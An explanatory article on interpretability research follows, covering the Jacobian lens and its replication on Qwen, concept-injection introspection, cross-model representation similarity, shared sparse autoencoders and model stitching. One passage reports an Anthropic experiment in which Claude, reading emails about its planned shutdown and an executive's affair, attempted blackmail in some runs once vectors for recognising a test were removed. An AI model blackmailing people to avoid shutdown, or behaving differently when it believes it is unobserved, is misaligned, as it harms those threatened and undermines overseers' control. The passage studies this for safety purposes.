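A correct translation is good evidence about GPT-5's training because a model receives the token's number, not its characters, and the number doesn't indicate the meaning. A model could guess that a strange token is Chinese, but it is very unlikely to guess repeatedly that it means "watch explicit videos for free". GPT-5 must have learned the meaning from text that contained the token. Finke calls this strong evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5 and gpt-oss on phrases from adult websites, which seems fair if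 "phrases" is read strictly.

GPT-5's correct answers do not show that OpenAI trained on the websites themselves. Some of the phrases also appear on GitHub, the code-sharing site, both as spam and in lists of words for moderators to block. GPT-5 tended to answer correctly more often for phrases with more GitHub results, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Finke treats this as only weak evidence that GitHub was the source, since a phrase that is common there may be common everywhere. Wrong answers are also weak evidence that a token was missing from the training data, because GPT-5 could have seen it a few times without learning what it meant.

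The conclusion about GPT-5 rests on GPT-5's own answers. Finke used the open weights only to choose which of 200,000 tokens to try. He did not test tokens with shorter lists, so it is unclear how much better this was than picking odd-looking Chinese tokens by eye. The answers also don't show how long the lists inside GPT-5 are. Searching a related open model and then testing the closed model directly would still be a useful method for other studies.

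### What a relative may share

OpenAI has published less about what else its models might have in common. Willison's *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* quotes the model card, which describes the gpt-oss training data as text only, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI also filtered the data for safety. GPT-5 and gpt-oss may have been trained on different selections of text, even if they share many of the same sources.

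OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with worked examples and reinforcement learning, a method that the DeepLearning.AI article describes as similar to the one for o3. OpenAI has not disclosed the details, including whether it trained gpt-oss on the outputs of a larger model. If it did, similar behaviour in the two models would be weaker evidence of similar features, because distillation can teach a small model to give a large model's answers, but the small model may compute them in another way.

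When an open and a closed model share a tokenizer, they divide a prompt into the same pieces, so researchers can compare them token by token. The shared tokenizer does not align the directions in the models' internal representations. Researchers therefore have to measure how far the two models agree, even when the same developer made both.

An outsider could look for a counterpart to OpenAI's toxic persona feature in gpt-oss-20b by fine-tuning the model on bad advice and using Arditi's dictionaries to see which entries become more active. If one behaved like the feature in GPT-4o, it would be more plausible that OpenAI's newer models have something similar. If none did, the reason might be the model's size, its filtered data or a gap in the dictionary.

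## A finding in Claude repeated on Qwen

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude works out some of its answers using a small set of internal representations, each tied to a word it could say. The method, called the Jacobian lens (J-lens), requires only a model's weights and some short passages of text, so outsiders could try it on Qwen.

Success on a second model can mean three things. The method may transfer, so that the same procedure gives readable results on Qwen. The phenomenon may transfer, so that Qwen also represents a concept it never writes down and uses it to reach an answer. Or a particular feature may transfer, so that Claude's direction for "spider" has a counterpart in Qwen that responds to the same texts and has the same effects. Transfer of the method is the easiest to show, and it doesn't imply either of the others.

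### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose an activation in the middle of a model changed slightly. Which words would the model become more likely to write, now or later? For a single prompt, the answer comes from a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how fast each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in the earlier one does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average these tables over many positions and prompts:

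J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and then do what the model does after its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the few highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation.

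An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding without J(ℓ). That works only if the middle layers represent a word in the same way as the final one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list for "spider" in W is (0, 1) but a middle layer represents spiders with the activation (2, 0). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If the later layers typically move the first number into the second place, J(ℓ) turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the score is 2. In Claude's last few layers, the two lenses agree.

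The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular prompt. But if a direction raises a word's score by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the average is zero and the lens misses it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours what they call coherent features, directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way.

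Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of Claude's activations accounts for at most about 10% of their variance.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether Claude uses it, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

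For example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation be (3.3, 0.4, 2). It contains 3 parts of spider, 0.5 parts of ant and a remainder perpendicular to both:

before: 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3.3, 0.4, 2)

after: 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.3, 2.4, 2)

When they made this exchange at every token, Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The new answer was correct for the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

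Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% in Sonnet 4.5. If the "spider" vector overlapped with the one for "8", so that exchanging it inserted the answer directly, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that Claude represents the spider before it computes the number of legs.

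Gurnee and colleagues make a broader claim, that the J-space acts as a workspace. On this account, it is a shared format for the few concepts a model is currently reasoning with, and many later parts of the network can read it. Three more experiments support this:

- They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about a capital, a language and a continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges worked, rising to 101 at double strength.
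- They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude answered questions about a Spanish passage. It then called the passage French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.
- They built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations, and split it in two. Exchanging only the J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the rest changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

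The third experiment is the best evidence that the J-space is special and not just one convenient place to intervene. The lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so some advantage was expected. But that effect alone does not explain the result, because the output was a different word from the concept exchanged.

The researchers acknowledge limits to the workspace claim. Exchanging one concept for another tended to fail when the original was only weakly present in the lens, as with number words. The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words, and nobody can make sense of some of the readings.

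### What held on Qwen 3.6 27B

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat several of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Their results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. Anthropic also gave them an early draft, so their work was not entirely independent, though Google DeepMind is a competitor of Anthropic.

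They fitted their own lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a public collection of text. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, where activations are unusually large. Using so few prompts is reasonable because Anthropic had found that ten were enough to beat the older lenses on Claude. They needed new test questions because Qwen could not do everything that Claude could.

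| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the item the model has chosen to name, such as a sport | Replacement reached the top five answers in 88% of trials | Weak but positive effect |
| Comparing J-lens vectors between layers | Clear early, middle and late blocks | Similar but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Concept appeared in the lens | Moderate success |
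| Finding and replacing a concept across languages | Worked | Worked |
| Finding the intended word behind a typo | Worked | Worked |
| Finding a concept by association | Worked | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step factual questions | 54% to 70% of exchanges changed the answer as predicted | Some effect, but replacing the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Worked | Failed |
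| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Worked | Failed |

The cross-language result is the clearest success. The prompt to Claude asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. Replacing "big" with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Reading the concept and replacing it both worked in the equivalent tests on Qwen.

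Qwen's results differed from Claude's on the two-step questions, which matter more to the workspace claim. Swapping the answers worked better overall than swapping the intermediate concepts, though the two worked about equally well on some prompts. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia suspect that their questions paired words that are too closely related, such as "France" and "Paris". If the vectors for those two words have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one unit of "France" also adds half a unit along "Paris". Replacing France with China could then change the capital without Qwen taking the intermediate step.

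In Claude, the difference in depth counts against this explanation. The Qwen experiment provides no such evidence, so it does not establish that Qwen reasons through the country. The researchers' view that the questions were too easy is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the result. Questions whose answers are unrelated to the intermediate concepts would be a fairer test.

They attribute the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes of their own or to Qwen's weaker abilities. Until someone separates these explanations, the failures are weak evidence that Qwen lacks a workspace. Still, Nanda goes too far when he says in the summary of *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, his own post of his commentary, that they replicated "the core claims". They showed that the lens reads meaningful concepts in Qwen and that some of these affect its output, but they did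 not cleanly replicate the strongest causal result in Claude.

The team also fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters. Processing four prompts took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 processors. The lens seemed to do reasonably well on their tests, but they did not check it closely, so the trial mainly shows that the method is feasible at that size.

### Chinese tokens on ambiguous sentences

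Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, and a single one can represent a whole phrase. The lens can therefore show ideas in Qwen that would take several tokens to write in English. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed four such tokens: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence").

The researchers first saw the Chinese tokens in the lens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The text could be ordinary prose up to the comma, but the line break suggests a song or poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared shortly after the Chinese tokens. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much less common and the genre appeared earlier. The Chinese tokens also appeared on crossword clues, quotations and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles.

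To test whether Qwen uses these representations, the researchers steered it away from them by subtracting their directions. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun on "beat". When steered, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Over 50 answers to each of six prompts, steering made Qwen recognise puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often.

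Nanda and his colleagues rightly call these results preliminary. They chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent. They also increased the steering until just before the answers became incoherent, so some of the effect may be general damage to the model. Removing the directions entirely, rather than steering against them, did very little. The tokens may also mark confusion rather than an attempt to resolve it.

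Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that the lens cannot label. Gurnee and colleagues have experimented with J-lens vectors for phrases of several tokens, and such vectors could be used to look for "what does this mean" in Claude. Without such a test, the absence of these tokens from Claude's readings may reflect only a difference in vocabulary.

### Tests on other models

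By 10 July 2026, Neuronpedia offered lenses for 12 models, including some from the Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen families, according to *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). Another collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers Gemma 3 27B and Qwen models with 4 to 122 billion parameters. Other researchers can use these lenses instead of fitting their own, but they still have to run the experiments to replicate a finding.

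*MicroLens* (2026) reports new experiments on two sets of factual questions. Replacing one entity with another along J-lens vectors produced the new entity's answer for 73% of pairs in one set and 45% in the other. At the same layers, the rates were 2% and 16% with the logit lens, and at most 1% with random edits of the same size. J-lens replacement was less effective when the original word ranked low in the lens, which matches the pattern in Claude. In one example from Gemma 3 4B, the lens showed formatting tokens at "comfortable", and replacing the word along J-lens vectors did not change Gemma's answer, "uncomfortable".

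*MicroLens* also tested a simpler intervention, pushing the activation at the last token towards a desired answer, and found that the logit lens did better. For capital cities, the logit lens directions made the chosen answer the top prediction for 90% of items from layer 7 onwards, while the J-lens directions did so only from layer 28. The best lens therefore depends on whether the experimenter wants to change a concept the model is still using or the word it is about to write.

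*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering GPT-2 small's next token at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. But Gurnee and colleagues had found the same ranking in Claude, and they regard it as a strength because they want the lens to show intermediate concepts rather than the next token.

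The J-lens also did worse on the post's second measure, predicting the words one to five positions further on. This result is harder to dismiss because the task is closer to the lens's purpose. However, neither measure tests whether the lens can detect an unspoken concept, and models as small as GPT-2 may do little two-step reasoning for it to detect.

One of the post's practical warnings, that a lens can appear to win by listing common tokens whatever the prompt, applies to any lens. In the post's test, after most of the entries in J(ℓ) were set to zero, the J-lens appeared to win at seven of the 11 layers by listing commas and other common tokens, with only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts.

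Researchers disagree somewhat about how far ahead the lens's readings extend. Anthropic's definition includes every later token in a prompt, and Nanda notes that most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from these later tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical account in which the readings break down into a few concepts and short-range predictions. The two views are compatible if what matters is the next few words, but they suggest caution in treating a reading as a long-term plan.

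### Does the lens find a concept or only a word?

Safety researchers want to use the lens to detect suspicions that a model does not write down. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The unmodified model said in its reasoning 71% of the time that this was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers deleted J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

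Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test helped prevent the blackmail. Nanda's more mundane explanation is that the deletion may mainly stop Claude from writing those words, and that a reasoning trace that never mentions a test will lead to different decisions. The spider experiment avoids this problem because Claude answers without writing any reasoning first. For the blackmail experiment, a useful control would be to ban the same words from the output while leaving the activations alone.

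Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. An auditor who sees "fake" in the readings has a reason to investigate, but would still need other evidence that Claude had recognised a test. Nanda planned to try the lens on Gemini.

### Injected concepts and self-report

Researchers have also repeated a second Claude finding on open models. In the concept-injection experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations, told Claude that a thought might have been injected, and asked whether it noticed one. One way to make a vector for lightning is to record a model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about lightning" and subtract the average activation for other concepts.

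An answer counted as a success only if Claude both reported an injected thought and named the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms. For example, Opus 4.1 said it sensed something about algorithmic thinking when "algorithms" was injected. When the vector was too strong, Claude became absorbed in the concept instead of reporting it. Some versions trained only to be helpful claimed to notice thoughts when nothing had been injected.

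The J-lens study connects the two findings. Injecting a single J-lens vector while Sonnet 4.5 read the user's message made the model name the corresponding concept in most trials. The researchers then switched off the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best copy J-space content between tokens, and the reporting rate fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate. So, at least in Sonnet, the report seems to depend on information passing through the J-space.

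Several teams have reproduced concept injection on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Vogel did so in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, followed by Lederman and Mahowald with other open models. The paper's own experiments found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and signs that the mechanisms for reporting an injection and for refusing requests work against each other.

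*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter design on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected the concept only while Qwen processed the first part of the conversation, so the injection could not directly push Qwen towards "yes" as it replied. They examined the logits as well as the sampled text, and the logits carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected. If the nine are equally likely, that is about as informative as narrowing them down to three.

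Two larger models showed the same effect, and in all three the signal weakened in the final layers. A researcher who saw only the written answers could easily have missed the effect. Claude's 20% comes from written answers, so comparing it with a measurement made on Qwen's logits would be misleading.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) studies open models' wrong guesses to separate noticing an injection from identifying it. A model might correctly report an injected thought but call it "apple" when the concept was "lightning". The researchers argue that detection does not depend on the content, so a single success rate for both combines two abilities. The results also varied a lot with the prompt's wording, although some evidence of detection remained after the researchers controlled for a general tendency to say yes.

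*Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that much smaller models can learn to detect injections reliably through training. The result makes the ability easier to study, but does not show that the models had it before training or that a trained detector works the same way as Claude's.

### Whether Claude and Qwen share a feature

In both cases, the method used on Claude also works on Qwen. The phenomenon found in Claude also appears in Qwen fairly well for concept injection, but only in part for the J-space. Neither case tests whether any particular feature in Claude has a match in Qwen.

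The word "spider" can appear in readings from both models, but this doesn't show that they represent it the same way, because the label comes from the experimenter. The J-lens produces a vector for every token in a model's vocabulary, whether or not the model uses that vector, so any two models with "spider" in their vocabularies will both have a vector with that label. Concept injection has the same limitation, since researchers build and label a separate "lightning" vector inside each model.

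One real test would be to compare readings on the same texts, as with the toxic persona feature. Another is to see whether one model's "spider" vector can replace the other's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tries this by fitting a rotation that maps one model's J-lens vectors for some words onto the other's, then using it to transfer steering vectors between the models. Outsiders can attempt this only between open models.

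## How far different models share features

A rotation can map one model's concepts onto another's only if both models arrange those concepts in roughly the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim of such similarity. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind the things people perceive.

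The hypothesis predicts that models will become more alike as they grow larger and more capable, even when one is trained on text and the other on images. It does not predict that two models' activations will have the same numerical values.

### Different positions, same distances

Suppose two invented models represent three words with two numbers each.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
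| cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| car | (4, 5) | (−5, 4) |

Model B's arrangement of words is model A's turned through 90 degrees, so each word's position differs between the models, but the distances between words are the same. In both models, "cat" and "dog" are 3 apart, "dog" and "car" are 4 apart, and "cat" and "car" are 5 apart.

A direction copied from one model to the other would still fail. If the direction (1, 0) measures how noisy something is in model A, it gives 1 for the cat and 4 for both the dog and the car. In model B, the same direction gives −1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and −5 for the car, values unrelated to noise.

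Researchers therefore compare the relations between items instead of their positions. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, they found the k closest items in each model, calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists, and then averaged over all items. In the example with k = 1, both models have the same closest word for each item ("dog" for "cat", "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "car"), so the score is 1.

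Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares all the relations at once:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per text and the average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating or uniformly stretching one model's activations doesn't change the score. A third measure, SVCCA, finds the directions in the two models along which their activations correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations.

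### Evidence for convergence, and problems with the measures

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

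"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models may come to represent data in similar ways. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. However, the match between language models' representations of captions and vision models' representations of the corresponding pictures reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

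Some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the similarity measure CKA rises with the width of the activations, even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

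Their correction is to shuffle which caption goes with which picture, recompute the score many times, and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then rescale the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 is corrected to 0.20. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The same correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

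Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Both studies used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so an item's nearest neighbour could be only loosely related to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a pool that large, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to one naming the same make.

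This is a serious problem for the claim that text and images lead to the same representation. It matters less for comparisons such as Llama with Qwen, because Koepke and colleagues found that scores for models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the pool grew.

### Similarity between language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 open language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that language models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

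Much of the similarity behind the high early score may come from the models' architecture or from the measure, rather than from training. Pairs of models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained pairs scored 0.612 in the same comparison. The activations also had more dimensions than there were problems, which is when raw CKA is most inflated.

Inflation does not easily explain the drop from the early to the late layers, since both scores were computed on the same problems. But each model's last layers prepare predictions over its own vocabulary, so these layers would probably differ even if the models reasoned in the same way.

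Similarity was also higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). This fits poorly with the idea that models become alike by representing reality correctly, although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern.

Usama and Chang also tested whether a probe trained to predict if one model's answers were correct worked on another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the information that predicted correctness changed at most 5.5% of answers. They take this to mean that models share the information without using it, but a gain of three points is weak evidence that they share much of it.

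### Matching features by their activity

None of these scores shows whether a particular feature in one model has a counterpart in another. One way to look for one is to run the same text through both models and their sparse autoencoders, then pair the features whose strengths rise and fall together. If a feature has strengths of 0, 3, 0 and 1 on four tokens and a feature in the other model has strengths of 0, 6, 0 and 2, their correlation is 1, even though the second feature is twice as strong. The two features' directions can also have different numbers of entries without affecting the correlation.

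The simplest version of the comparison requires models that divide text into the same tokens. Lan and colleagues used it in 2024 on two small Pythia models and on two generations of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models of different sizes, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

After pairing the features, the researchers compared the two sets of feature directions with SVCCA. The score peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Early layers scored about 0.35, and randomly paired features scored less than 0.035. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave a similar pattern but peaked at only 0.22. The middle layers are therefore the most similar, but the degree of similarity depends heavily on the measure.

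The researchers also tested features for groups of concepts. Features for emotions and time scored 0.62, and those for nature and people scored 0.63, but those for countries and people scored 0.03. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely group countries with people. However, the low score could be due to a difference in layers, because the successful tests compared layer 10 of both models, while the failed one compared layer 10 of the smaller model with layer 19 of the larger.

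Their results don't support their suggestion that practitioners could develop interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model, because the matching needed activations and a trained dictionary from both models. A better use of the matching would be to find a feature in the small model and then look for its counterpart in the large one.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

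Even two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features between seeds.

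The problem appeared in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, the type OpenAI used for GPT-4, were less consistent than the older type that penalises feature strengths. Any comparison between two models therefore needs a baseline that compares two dictionaries for the same model. If 70% of Llama's features have no match in a second dictionary for Llama, the lack of a match in Qwen is weak evidence that the two models differ.

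Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Later work suggests that stable features, those that reappear in new training runs, are the more important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text.

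The unstable features were not just noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial data with known features, the autoencoders could find the right subspace (such as a plane within a larger space) but divide it differently each time.

For example, suppose a model's activation is (1, 2). One dictionary could have entries for the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another for (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8):

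1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2)

2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2)

The two dictionaries have no direction in common, yet both rebuild the activation exactly and cover the same plane. Comparing them entry by entry will therefore show no match, even though their planes are identical.

CKA and SVCCA compare whole sets of directions, while feature matching depends on which directions each autoencoder learned. Two models can therefore score high on CKA or SVCCA even when many of their features have no match. Mismatches can also come from the models themselves, since two models can hold the same information and use it differently.

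### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models at once makes the autoencoder divide their activations in the same way. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* with four base models of about 1 billion parameters, each from a different family. They first grouped the tokens into matching pieces of text, since the models use different tokenizers.

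The models share a numbered list of entries, but each model has its own encoder and decoder, so entry 500, for example, corresponds to a different direction in each model. In half of the training steps, the researchers scale each model's strengths to the same overall size, add them up for each entry, and activate, in all four models, the k entries with the highest totals. In the other half, they use one randomly chosen model to select the active entries, so that the dictionary also works with one model at a time.

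Training also rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing one model's activations from another model's entry strengths. Without this reward, the same entry could stand for cats in one model and commas in another.

The table shows the fraction of variance that each reconstruction explained when the models were run separately.

| Model | Dictionary of its own | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.804 |
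| Llama 3.2 | 0.807 | 0.794 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.812 | 0.795 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.868 | 0.821 |
| Average | 0.831 | 0.803 |

The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the average. Combining strengths from one model with directions from another still explained about 75% of the variance. For the same text, each model activated 128 entries, and on average 59 of them were active in all four. The correlation between models was 1.8 times as high for an entry's strengths as for those of features matched after separate training.

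Shared entries did not always do the same thing in every model. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each labelled entry reflected the input and how strongly it affected the output. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. Some entries steered all four models towards the same concept, but entries that detected particular tokens never steered any of them. Only about 11% of the shared automatic labels tested were clear enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

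To test whether the models agree because training rewarded agreement, the researchers froze the dictionary and added new models, training only an encoder and decoder for each. When they left one of the four original models out of the dictionary's training and added it later, the reconstructions retained an average of 97.9% of the variance explained by that model's own dictionary. Hunyuan-1.8B, which another company released after they had trained the dictionary, was reconstructed slightly better with the frozen dictionary than with its own.

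This is stronger evidence, because the frozen entries could not change to fit the new model. But the researchers still trained the new encoder to work with entries selected using the original models, and the new decoder could learn its own directions. The test therefore shows that a common list of features can describe all these models well, but not that autoencoders trained independently on each model would find the same list.

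Three versions of the shared dictionary trained from different seeds also reconstructed activations almost equally well, but they may not have contained the same entries. The original models were all small base models, and the text was English, so the result may not extend to large chat models. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a shared feature space in LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models, which they used to transfer knowledge between the models.

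### Stitching one model to another

If two models have similar arrangements, a simple map should convert activations from one into activations for the other. Researchers call this stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset:

h(B) ≈ h(A) P + b

In the example with the cat, dog and car, the map is a rotation that turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so the noise direction (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). In model B, that direction gives readings of 1 for the cat and 4 for the dog and the car, the same as (1, 0) gives in model A.

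For real models, Chen and colleagues ran the same text through both models and fitted P and b to minimize the squared error. They also fitted a map in the opposite direction and trained the two maps to undo each other. To test the maps, they ran the first part of one model, converted its activation, and ran the rest of the second model on the result.

The table shows the average loss when predicting the next token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token. Lower values are better.

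| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Stitching works best with GPT-2, where a model that starts as GPT-2 small and finishes as GPT-2 medium performs almost as well as GPT-2 small alone. Chen and colleagues are too generous to Gemma when they describe the stitched models' performance as close to the originals'. Going from the 2B model into the 9B one raises the loss by 0.92, so the correct token typically gets about 40% of the probability the 9B model would give it.

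Single directions can transfer better than whole activations. The researchers trained probes on the smaller Pythia model for eight classification tasks, then applied them without retraining to the larger model's activations, which they had converted using the map. On average, these probes were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on it directly.

Steering vectors transferred less reliably. The researchers built vectors to make the two Gemma models answer in other European languages, then compared each transferred vector with one made in the target model. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well, and for others it had almost no effect, with few cases in between. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

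The map can also convert an entire sparse autoencoder. The converted version did worse than one trained on the larger model, but it was a good starting point for further training. For the Pythia models, it reduced the computation needed to reach a high explained variance by 30% to 50%.

Stitching could also show whether the direction for emergent misalignment in one open model has a counterpart in another.

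### Which features transfer best

To find out what kind of feature transfers, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. For example, "She packed socks, shirts and hats" might become "He sold lamps, rugs and chairs". They would call a feature for the last item in a list structural, because it would be active in both sentences, and a feature for clothing semantic, because it would be active only in the first.

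Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features transferred more consistently than semantic features, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions mainly to represent more specific meanings, while its features for basic grammar and structure stay much the same.

When Son and colleagues removed low-level features such as punctuation from their comparison of the Gemma models, the highest average correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding. But Son and colleagues compared features only by when they were active, whereas Chen and colleagues also took into account each feature's effect on the next token. The two studies also used different models, so they don't directly contradict each other.

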